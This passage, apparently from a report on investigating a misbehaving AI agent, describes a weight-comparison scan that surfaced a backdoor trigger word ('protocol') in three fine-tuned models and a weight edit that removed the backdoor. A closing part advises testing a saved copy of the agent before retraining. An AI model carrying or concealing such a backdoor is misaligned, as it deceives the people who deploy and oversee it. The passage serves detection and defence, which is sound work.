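The company could also look for the string in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. In three models whose trigger included the word "protocol", the scan ranked that word first, third and fifth. Harmless decoy words ranked as high as second, so the company would still need to test each candidate. A small edit to the weights based on the recovered word removed the backdoor, while every alternative the researchers tried failed.

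The company should run all of these tests on a saved copy of the agent before any training. After training on the five jobs, the agent may behave well on them whatever caused the bad behavior, and the company will no longer be able to use the replays to tell the explanations apart.
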